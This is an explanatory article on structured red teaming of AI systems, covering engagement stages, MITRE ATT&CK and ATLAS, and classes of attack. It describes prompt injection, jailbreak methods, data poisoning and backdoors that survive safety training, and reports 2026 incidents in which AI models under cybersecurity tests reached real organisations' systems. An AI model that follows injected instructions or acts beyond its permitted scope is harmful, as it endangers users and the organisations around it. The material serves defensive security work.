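# Structured red teaming of AI systems: scope, methods and the frameworks used to plan it

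## Red teams, AI systems and the attacks that are tested

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a chosen adversary would, so that its defenders can repair weaknesses before a real adversary finds them. The attackers are the red team and the defenders are the blue team. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the names to American war games in which blue teams played against enemy red teams; cybersecurity adopted the names, and AI developers borrowed them from there. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Under NIST's definition, the team demonstrates both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, so an attack that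 the blue team stops still yields a finding.

In the AI field, red teaming now covers three activities. One is attacking an AI system, which includes the trained model and the data, tools, software and users around it. The red team acts as a thief or saboteur would, and it succeeds when it has, for instance, copied a customer file or caused an unauthorised payment. Another is eliciting harmful output from a model. Testers learn what the model should never produce and try different prompts until it produces it. CSET reports that many people understand AI red teaming to mean this second activity. These two activities overlap, since an attacker may need forbidden output to achieve another goal, but a tester who gets a chatbot to produce an insult has not yet shown that any adversary could gain by it.

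AI red teaming can also mean using AI to attack conventional computer systems, for example by having a language model search a company network for weaknesses. Criminals also use AI this way. *Updates* (2026), the release notes for an attack catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the new entries for October. This reference does not cover the use of AI against conventional systems.

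### Scans, penetration tests and benchmarks

Organisations test their security in several ways, and suppliers do not always name them consistently. The simplest is the vulnerability scan, in which a program identifies the operating system and applications on a machine and compares them with a database of known flaws. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), scanners quickly find outdated software, missing patches and faulty settings, but they also report many flaws that do not exist and find only "surface" vulnerabilities, which exist independently of any others. Several low-risk flaws can combine into a serious one, so a scanner that rates each of them low gives its user false confidence.

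A penetration test goes further, because the testers exploit the flaws to confirm that they are real. They also look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would.

The line between a penetration test and a red-team exercise is less sharp, since NIST's guide counts the defenders' ability to detect an attack among the things a penetration test can measure. The two differ mostly in aim. Penetrify's *What is Red Team?*, a security vendor's glossary entry, describes red-team jobs as lasting weeks to months, pursuing a set goal and giving the defenders little warning, while a penetration test tries to discover vulnerabilities comprehensively. A vendor's glossary is weak evidence for a definition, but NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry supports this description, saying that the blue team must defend over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions.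 On a payroll system, for example, a penetration tester would try to list every way in, while a red team would act as one plausible thief, try to reach the salary file, and record whether and when anyone noticed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on any model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists several benchmarks, including HarmBench for prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training and AgentDojo for instructions hidden in the data that an agent's tools return. The result is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. Because the inputs stay the same, the scores of two models can be compared, which is usually not possible with the findings of two red teams. However, a fixed list does not adapt when an attempt fails, and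 it cannot cover the particular documents, permissions and people around a model in one company. A red team can use a benchmark or a scanner as one of its tools, but it still needs a person to notice when two harmless-looking results are connected.

### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is a single red-team job with set limits. NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and an ordinary red-team engagement against a company network has much the same phases.

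Before a red-team exercise starts, the client and the team agree on written rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, by what means, at what times, and when it must stop. Testing begins only after management has signed them. The agreement matters because, as NIST notes, a test can damage a system or put it out of operation, and even experienced testers cannot fully remove that risk. Testers who receive a list of network addresses should also check that the addresses belong to the client, since an attack on somebody else's server would be unauthorised.

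The team then does reconnaissance, collecting what an adversary could learn: domain registration records, employees' names from the company's web pages, the machines that respond on the network and the software they run. How much the team knows beforehand depends on the adversary it plays. In NIST's outsider scenario, the testers receive little beyond a range of addresses, while in the insider scenario they start behind the firewall with some access.

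Exploitation turns a suspected weakness into access. An old example is SQL injection, named after the language used to write database queries. A web application inserts whatever a visitor types into a query. If the visitor types a database command where the program expects a name, the database executes it. Many exploits give the attacker only partial control, or only a better view of the network. If one fails, the team tries another.

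The team moves through the network from the first compromised machine. It installs its own tools, gathers passwords, raises its privileges and reaches machines that nobody can contact from outside. Each new machine calls for fresh reconnaissance, so NIST draws a loop from the attack phase back to discovery. A receptionist's computer may be of little value in itself, but repeating the loop shows how far an adversary could get from there.

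In its report, the red team describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs. It also compares the logs it kept throughout the exercise with the defenders' records to see which steps raised an alarm.

Reports of this kind need common names for what the attacker did. Most security teams take them from MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the "why" of an action and a technique is the "how". A procedure is the exact way a given attacker carries out a technique.

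An attacker who steals passwords, for example, is using the tactic Credential Access (TA0006). One technique for this is OS Credential Dumping (T1003), which means copying login details out of the operating system. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATT&CK* page lists a narrower sub-technique, T1003.001, in which the attacker takes those details from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. As an example of a procedure, Palo Alto Networks describes an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and read the credentials from its memory. A defender who finds T1003.001 in a report knows to watch LSASS, whatever script the red team used.

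The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026. A report should state which version it follows, because the names change between releases. For example, the April 2026 release split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, is also organized into tactics and techniques.

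### The parts of an AI system and where outsiders reach them

According to CSET, testing only the language model misses weaknesses that arise when an application exchanges data with other services, such as a search engine or a weather service. A red team therefore begins by mapping the application's parts and asking whether outsiders can get text or files into each one.

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' emails. The assistant uses a large language model, which takes in text and generates text. Ahead of the customer's message, the developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on tone, refunds and what to keep confidential. The customer cannot edit the system prompt, but their message enters the model as part of the same stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate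 channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker send instructions where the developer expected data. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection.

The assistant also needs information about the retailer's products, which retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply. In RAG, software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input before the model answers. Some of the documents will be the retailer's own, but others may be suppliers' manuals, web pages or old correspondence. Anyone who can change one of them can insert text into the model's input without writing to the assistant.

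Some systems have a memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions that the software adds to later inputs. If an outsider's sentence gets into one of these notes, it reappears in a later session, perhaps one with a different task.

Tools let the model take actions such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. The surrounding software reads a tool call from the model's output, executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. A system that repeats this cycle, with the model choosing the actions, is an agent. Each tool matters to a tester because its results may contain an outsider's text and calls to it may do what an outsider wants. Output needs attention even in a system without tools, because anyone who can influence the model's text can also affect a program that displays it on a web page or runs it as a command with no human check.

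AI systems run on hosting that is familiar to security testers. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine several models, distinguishes three layers: application (models, databases and tools), software (frameworks and libraries) and hardware (processors, memory and network). Outsiders send requests to the servers, and the libraries often come from outside developers.

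The training pipeline is the part of the system furthest from the customer, and outsiders can tamper with it long before the assistant goes into service. NVIDIA's AI red team follows the pipeline from data collection through processing, training, evaluation and deployment to monitoring, and warns that a compromise of any one part is likely to affect the others, upstream as well as downstream. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Attackers can also tamper with the human feedback used in training, or with a finished model that a company downloads from somebody else and adapts.

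### Classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it perform wrongly, obtain confidential information or, with generative models, get round restrictions on use. They also sort attacks by the attacker's access, which is the more practical question when planning an engagement. Some attackers can only send queries, while others can also alter training data, the model itself, or a web page that the system will retrieve. The table largely follows their classes. Its last row adds conventional software flaws, which they leave to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies but which a red team has to cover.

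| Class | Mechanism | Access the attacker needs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it | Control of the input; knowledge of the model helps | Wrong decisions, such as malware that passes a filter |
| Poisoning | Plants data or altered weights that later cause misbehaviour | Write access to some training data, a document store or the model | Lower accuracy, false answers, or a hidden trigger |
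| Supply-chain tampering | Doctors a model, dataset or software package that the victim then uses | Control of something the victim downloads | A compromise in every application built on it |
| Extraction and privacy attacks | Infers training data, prompts or model details from the answers | Queries | Exposed personal data or trade secrets; a copied model |
| Direct prompt injection | As the user, enters instructions that override the developer's | Queries | Disclosed instructions or data; misused functions |
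| Indirect prompt injection | Places instructions in content that the model will take in | Control of a web page, email or document; no account | Harm to the user: leaked data, false answers, unwanted actions |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that safety training fails to stop it | Queries | Output that the developer forbids |
| Misuse of an agent's tools or memory | Steers tool calls, or leaves text in memory for later sessions | A way to inject instructions into an agent that has permissions | Stolen data, executed code, effects that persist |
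| Denial of service | Triggers costly computation or blocks a function | Queries, control of retrieved content, or training data | A slow, expensive or useless service |
| Conventional software flaws | Exploits a bug, a weak setting or a missing password around the model | Usually a network connection to the faulty component | Control of the server; theft of data or models |

Evasion is the classic attack on classification models. Vassilev and colleagues cite known cases, including one in which a vision system misclassified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. The difficulty of such an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and observe outputs. Researchers run white-box tests, which assume an unusually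 well-informed adversary, to learn how bad the worst case is. A red team that plays an outsider should not report a white-box result as though the outsider could have achieved it. However, inputs crafted on a freely available model sometimes also work on a closed one, so an outsider may be able to develop a white-box attack on the open model and use it against the closed one.

Poisoning and supply-chain tampering overlap. Most people would call it poisoning if an attacker slips bad examples into data that the victim collects, and supply-chain tampering if the victim installs a finished model with a hidden trigger, though Vassilev and colleagues classify the second case as both. A model with such a trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until a certain word or pattern appears in the input, so ordinary acceptance tests tend to miss it. Researchers have found backdoors that survived both later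 fine-tuning by the user and additional safety training, and a buyer cannot check a model's weights for sabotage the way a programmer can check source code.

Extraction attacks have targets of very different value, including system prompts and personal data. Vassilev and colleagues report work in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that developers should assume users will eventually see a system prompt. Certain models revealed email addresses in their context at rates above 8%, but sometimes assigned them to the wrong person, so a tester who obtains what looks like a customer record has to check it against the real one before calling it a leak.

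Testers often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but they are different attacks. A jailbreak gets around restrictions on what a model may produce, typically those instilled by its safety training. Prompt injection overrides the instructions of whoever set the system its task. For example, a customer who persuades the retailer's assistant to disclose its refund rules has used prompt injection, which can succeed without any failure of safety training. Many jailbreaks exploit a gap between general training and safety training. A model may have learned to handle a rare language or an unusual encoding from its general training data, while its safety training never covered requests in that form. Other jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its tendency to refuse, for instance through role-play.

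In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that, once an assistant processes it, makes the assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the message spreads like a worm. In another demonstration, injected instructions made a model request a web address under the attacker's control, with the user's private data included in the address. The users in these cases did nothing wrong and may not notice anything unusual. When a model has tools, injected instructions can also make it take harmful actions, so agent misuse has its own row even though it usually starts with prompt injection. Attackers can also use indirect injection for denial of service, by planting a short instruction that tells the model to do a long, pointless task before it answers or not to use its search function.

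The conventional flaws are easy to overlook because they are ordinary. NVIDIA's team points out that MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects, has no authentication by default. The team also notes that people often turn off the password check when they start servers for Jupyter, a programming environment popular with data scientists. Some model files use Python's pickle format, so loading them can execute code. Exploiting these weaknesses requires no knowledge of machine learning.

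Attackers can also combine classes of attack. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a chain in which an injected prompt triggers a bug in a software library, and the bug causes rapid repeated access to certain rows of memory. The resulting electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which hold the model's weights, and the model then gives wrong answers. They offer the chain to illustrate how the layers interact, and few adversaries would go to such trouble. In a simpler combination, the attacker injects a prompt into a carelessly written application that passes a language model's output straight to the Python commands that execute text as code. NVIDIA's team describes such applications, and anyone who can inject a prompt into one can run a program on the server.

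## How testing an AI system differs from testing an infrastructure

AI specialists and network-security specialists both run red teams, but they mostly publish in separate literatures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares the stages of an engagement mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which attack networks, servers and ordinary software. The papers came from an earlier review by most of the same researchers, who are mostly at Carnegie Mellon University.

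None of the 99 AI papers reported pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals and rules with the system's owner), scanning, vulnerability analysis (deciding which suspected weaknesses are worth attacking) or exploiting conventional software. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the 69 cyber papers did. If red teams work the way these papers suggest, a cyber team testing the retailer's email assistant would examine the web server and the order database but not the language model, while an AI team would attack the model and overlook the server next to it that has no password.

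However, a count of papers is weak evidence of how red teams work. Consultants give their reports to clients, who seldom publish them. A researcher who attacks a freely available model on their own computer needs nobody's permission, so there is no pre-engagement stage to report. One who did negotiate terms might leave them out of a paper about a new jailbreak. The way the papers were sorted probably explains part of the result too, since a paper about attacking AI would go into the AI group. There are also exceptions. NVIDIA's team warns about unprotected servers as well as prompt injection, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) notes that instructions for human testers can include rules of engagement.

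The count is better evidence of what a newcomer can learn from the literature. None of the 99 AI papers gives an example of a team agreeing on scope with an owner. Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security vendor's summary of the underlying review, adds that 93 of the 99 papers tested only direct prompts, while about 5% covered RAG document stores and 1% covered training data. Only eight reported responsible disclosure. These figures are second-hand and the summary is inconsistent, giving the share of jailbreaking as 85% in one sentence and 93 of 99 in another.

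### What changes when a model is part of the system

A conventional penetration test looks for things like unauthorised access, stolen data or control over a machine. An attack on an AI system can succeed without any of these. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises security alerts and recommends how serious each one is. The attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them, rates a serious incident as minor and fails to pass it on to a human analyst. The attacker does this without stealing a password or exploiting a server.

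Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as a penetration. Their definition requires a feasible path for the attacker, an explicit threat model (who the attacker is and what they can do), observable behaviour that the AI governs, and a violated operational objective, in this case the accurate sorting of alerts. If the assistant misjudges an alert without an attacker's involvement, that is an error but not a penetration.

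Another difference is that a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same email differently from one run to the next. Suppose a red team hides an instruction in a supplier's manual, and the retailer's assistant then grants an undeserved refund in 3 of 20 attempts. After a single attempt, a tester might conclude either that the assistant is safe or that the attack always works. One success is enough to confirm a typical SQL injection, because the same input will keep working until a programmer changes the code.

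Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want reports to give the success rate or the conditions under which the attack can be reproduced, including the retrieved documents and the earlier conversation, since either can change the outcome. An attack with a low success rate may still be serious, because a fraudster can ask for a refund hundreds of times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

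When an attack on an AI system works, the tester often cannot find out why. After a SQL injection, a programmer can look for the line of code that puts the visitor's text into the query unchecked. If a planted instruction gets an AI assistant to grant a refund, no such line explains the decision. It came from a vast number of numerical weights, which researchers can so far interpret only in part. The team can reword the instruction or delete parts of it to see when the attack stops working. This shows which inputs matter, but not what went wrong inside the model. After a repair, the team should therefore try new versions of the attack as well as the original, because nobody can be sure that the repair dealt with the cause.

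Sinha and colleagues add that models fail in ways people do not predict, sometimes only in rare situations, so testers may not know where to look. They concede that conventional software can also be opaque, for instance when a tester has only a compiled program or a closed online service. Even then, somebody usually has the source code and can read it.

Many weaknesses in AI systems also have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying altered images that fool classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues judge that there has been little progress in making classifiers robust. Programmers can often fix a flaw in conventional software with a small code change, but when a developer trains a model to refuse one jailbreak, many other wordings of the same trick may still work.

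Ordinary security has a few problems like this, and Sinha and colleagues name two. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by starting on instructions before they know whether the program needs them. This leaves traces from which an attacker can infer secret data. Engineers can block particular Spectre attacks, but no general patch exists, because the shortcut is part of what makes the processors fast. The other is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which Internet networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. The protocol itself does not check these announcements, so a network can claim addresses that belong to somebody else. Too many networks depend on BGP for it to be replaced. In both cases, the industry patches known exploits, makes attacks harder and adds further layers of defence.

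Weaknesses that no patch can remove are therefore more common in AI than in ordinary security, where they are exceptions. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reports should handle them by separating classes of weakness from individual instances, as two existing lists do. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products. In a report to the retailer, indirect prompt injection would be the class, and "a supplier's manual can trigger a refund" would be the instance. The retailer can fix the instance by having an employee approve every refund, but the class remains, and the next tool connected to the assistant may introduce a new instance. Sinha and colleagues see one advantage over BGP, because AI developers are not yet locked into insecure designs and can still choose ones that do not rely on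 a perfectly secure model.

Finally, cyber red teams mainly look for harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, while AI red teams also look for harm to users. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed user, the user suffers first, and the company may suffer only if the case becomes known. There may also be no attacker, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work at Microsoft.

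Network specialists are poorly placed to judge such harm. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams consult psychologists or sociologists about it, and chemists or virologists if the engagement tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They also want teams to limit their members' exposure to disturbing output and offer support afterwards. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) proposes that members of the public take part too, so that the exercises centre on their communities' concerns.

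### Which discipline AI red teaming belongs to

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. They define red teaming as imitating an adversary, which a team does not do if it tests only one of the two. They also point out that secure components can form an insecure system, and that the right controls can make a system secure even when its components are not. Only a test of the whole system can show whether those controls work.

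They also expect cyber red teaming to expand to cover AI, because it did so with the Internet, cloud services and connected devices as each spread. The field already has established methods, disclosure procedures and tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which each bring many attack tools together. The open-source tools for attacking AI are largely research code, often without regular maintenance, and most don't cover the software around the model.

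The opposing view is that AI systems and ordinary software are fundamentally different, so red teaming should focus on the problems specific to each. Sinha and colleagues report that supporters of this view fear cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) with their own rules. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* quotes a panellist, Gavin Klondike, who calls AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it includes safety, ethics and system behaviour. Bajema (2024), in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, similarly argues that the most advanced models demand a range of strategies, "not just a tool recycled from cybersecurity". However, one can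 accept that red teaming is not enough by itself and still want security teams to do it.

The argument for separate disclosure bodies is the most practical part of this view. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the details become public once the vendor has had time to fix it. This works less well when no fix exists or when the same flaw affects many developers. It works least well for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Sinha and colleagues would keep the existing system but allow longer timelines and involve more parties. They mention a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data and told OpenAI. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this, as they say, but the case does not show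 whether an existing institution or a new one would coordinate better.

Carnegie Mellon has tried a compromise by putting a specialist AI team inside an established security institution, which gives each side much of what it wants. The university's Software Engineering Institute, where Sinha and Grimes work, started the first computer emergency response team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, researchers there decided in 2023 that AI needed its own response team.

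The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI red teaming as a subset of software testing in *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa. Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates the post to 26 November 2024. Spring and Bawa argue that the supposedly new features of AI have always been present in software. Their safety example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. Their reliability example is automated braking, which has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. On unpredictability, they point out that changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker control of NGINX, a popular web server, and that some faults come and go between runs. The Therac-25 had such a fault, a race condition, in which operations happen in the wrong order.

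The Therac-25 shows that testers of conventional software also have to deal with harm to the public. The comparison between AI and other software is weaker on unpredictability. Spring and Bawa invoke Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can establish in advance how an arbitrary program will behave. But such a program can still give the same answer to the same input every time. The NGINX flaw was dangerous, but a patch removed it. Race conditions are the closest parallel, because testers may have to repeat a test many times to catch one, although a programmer who finds the cause can fix it. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires some adaptation, and say that a single testing process would save organisations time and money. However, they define AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation, which would exclude the in-house teams at NVIDIA and Microsoft.

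Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, divide the work into two levels. Model red teaming (the micro level) looks for flaws in the trained model. System red teaming (the macro level) follows the whole project through inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They want both because many failures come from decisions people made long before there was a model to test. At the retailer, a system-level team would ask at the outset whether a language model should be able to grant refunds. A team that arrives after the launch can show that the refund tool is open to abuse, but by then the company may have reorganised its customer service around the tool.

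Like Sinha and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, but they object to treating red teaming as strictly adversarial. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking, which managers and lawyers can do too. This is sensible advice for running a project, but it makes the term so broad that a client who orders a red team may not know what they will get. The cybersecurity view is more useful for a single engagement with a fixed end date, because it requires the team to choose an adversary, map the whole system and agree on rules before attacking anything.

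### The charge of security theater

The term "red teaming" had already been criticised as vague. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six public cases: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and an exercise with various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some exercises had a specific purpose, such as investigating risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Even when the goal was broad, some testers with limited time kept attacking the same area because it was easy to get harmful output there.

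Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only three of the six cases, and only one team released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people more than they protect them. They did not call red teaming useless, and they acknowledged that companies may do better work in private.

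They also drew up a list of questions for future exercises. Before an exercise, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what safeguards it already has and how much risk is acceptable. During it, they should consider whether the team's resources match those of the adversary it plays. Afterwards, they should say who will fix the problems and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

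Later work has answered part of the criticism. Sinha, Feffer and their co-author Hoda Heidari helped write the 2025 comparison, which borrows the missing procedures from cybersecurity. Allahbakhsh and colleagues supply a criterion of success. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes how judges at DEF CON in 2024 spent a whole weekend evaluating every submitted flaw report by hand. Participants therefore had to convince a person that a flaw was real.

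But the first two are proposals and the third was a single event. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes the red teaming of generative AI as fragmented and short of standard methods. It takes this judgement from an earlier comparison of the AI and cyber literatures, apparently the Carnegie Mellon review, so it adds little independent support. The lack of a common standard for disclosure was one of the main gaps Feffer and colleagues found, and none of these works shows that developers now follow one.

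### Rules of engagement and the duties of each side

Rules of engagement limit the damage a test can do, but they also affect what it finds. Sinha and colleagues observe that the rules give priority to certain risks, methods and skills. If the retailer's rules allow only messages typed into the assistant, the team will never find the problem with the supplier's manual.

The rules for testing an AI system must settle some questions that do not arise with a server. The retailer and its red team would need to agree on which version of the model to test and what happens if the supplier updates it during the test. They would also need to decide whether the team may plant documents in the live document store, where the assistant could retrieve them while answering real customers, and what the team should do with any personal data the assistant reveals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which considers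 red teams that imitate the most capable attackers, suggests specifying the team's size and expertise, the length of the engagement, the team's initial access to internal code and how complex its malware may be. It also suggests a rule for weaknesses that the team finds but fails to exploit in the time available.

The retailer may not be able to grant all the permissions itself. If it rents its language model from another company, attacking the model may break that company's terms of use, and Sinha and colleagues report that leading model providers' usage policies often do not protect good-faith security research. The team should therefore also get the provider's consent, just as a network tester checks that every address on the list belongs to the client.

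The table below adapts the list of mutual duties that Sinha and colleagues drew up. The host is the organisation that owns the system.

| Matter | Duties of the host | Duties of the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and goals | State what to test, which adversaries to imitate and which reports or demonstrations it needs | Advise from experience, then put the host's goals first and keep to the rules and the threat model |
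| Legal protection | Protect good-faith testing, for example through bug bounties and research exemptions | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
| Disclosure | Set a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses as the policy requires |
| Coordination with other affected parties | Settle who is responsible and keep the team informed of progress | Follow the disclosure procedure if responsible; otherwise consider asking about progress |

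Reporting is also a joint task. The red team demonstrates the weakness, argues fairly for how serious it is, and works with the host on a remedy. Exaggeration may lead the host to spend money on the wrong problems, and the engagement achieves little if the host ignores a sound report.

If a developer and its testing partner misunderstand a test's boundaries, the model can reach real systems. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to stay inside a simulation. The tests measured the models' hacking skills, so the models were the attackers rather than the targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three affected organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a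 "misunderstanding" with its testing partner meant that they did, according to the statement in ITWeb's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. The partner, Irregular, had run tests for all four developers, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was available by mistake.

A written rule or a prompt instruction cannot keep a test within its limits if the network allows it out. Somebody has to check the network barrier before the test and watch the logs while it runs. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, from April, until July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a separate disclosure by OpenAI. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

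Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that does not settle who is liable. A former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It told the four developers about the problem in late July, but they disclosed it separately over seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Rules of engagement can specify beforehand who must inform outsiders and how soon.

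## MITRE ATLAS: how the catalogue records an attack on an AI system

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. As in ATT&CK, tactics are the attacker's aims and techniques are the methods. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defences against the techniques, and case studies, which describe particular attacks step by step. A red team can use the catalogue before an engagement to list attacks to try, and afterwards to label what it did.

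### Origins and growth

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020. Eleven other organisations took part, including, according to MITRE, IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, the universities of Toronto and Cardiff, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented the matrix as an aid for security analysts. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that most practitioners had yet to come to terms with attacks on machine learning.

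A year later the catalogue was still small, with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies, according to MITRE's release note *October 2021* (2021). MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK. It later wrote its own versions for AI, judging by the creation dates in *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue. Ten of these versions date from January 2022, two from 2023, one from 2024 and the last, Lateral Movement, from October 2025.

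Most of the early techniques concerned models that classify or predict. In November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft added attacks on generative AI, including large language models (MITRE, 2023). In September 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity, an agent security company, to add techniques for attacking AI agents, such as planting text in an agent's memory and stealing data through its tools. According to MITRE, that release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies.

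The catalogue has grown since then. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit one programme that ended a phase of work in April 2026 with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Some of that work may already be in the September release, so these figures cannot simply be added to the September totals. New entries also appear beneath old ones. Ten of the first 95 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 file (AML.T0000 to AML.T0053) date from 2026.

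### The sixteen tactics

The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, and MITRE links 14 of them to a tactic in ATT&CK. The table below lists the tactics in the order an attack might follow. The last column gives an invented example of each one, used against the retailer's email assistant.

| ATLAS tactic | ATT&CK tactic | Attacker's aim | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) | TA0043 | Gather information for planning | Emails customer service and studies the reply for signs of an AI agent |
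| Resource Development (AML.TA0003) | TA0042 | Obtain accounts, servers, models or tools | Registers a web domain that resembles a supplier's |
| Initial Access (AML.TA0004) | TA0001 | Get a first foothold in the system | Gets a doctored manual into the document store |
| AI Model Access (AML.TA0000) | None | Reach the model, directly or through a product | Writes to the assistant as a customer |
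| Execution (AML.TA0005) | TA0002 | Run malicious code | Makes the model write a command that a careless program then runs |
| Persistence (AML.TA0006) | TA0003 | Keep the foothold | Leaves an instruction in the assistant's memory |
| Privilege Escalation (AML.TA0012) | TA0004 | Gain higher permissions | Gets the assistant to use a tool meant only for staff |
| Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) | TA0005 | Avoid detection | Rewords the manual until a security filter lets it through |
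| Credential Access (AML.TA0013) | TA0006 | Steal account names and passwords | Finds a database password in the agent's settings |
| Discovery (AML.TA0008) | TA0007 | Learn about the system from inside | Asks the assistant which tools it has |
| Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015) | TA0008 | Reach other parts of the system | Uses the password to enter the order database |
| Collection (AML.TA0009) | TA0009 | Gather valuable data | Copies customer records into one file |
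| AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001) | None | Tailor an attack to the target model | Tries out wordings on a similar model at home |
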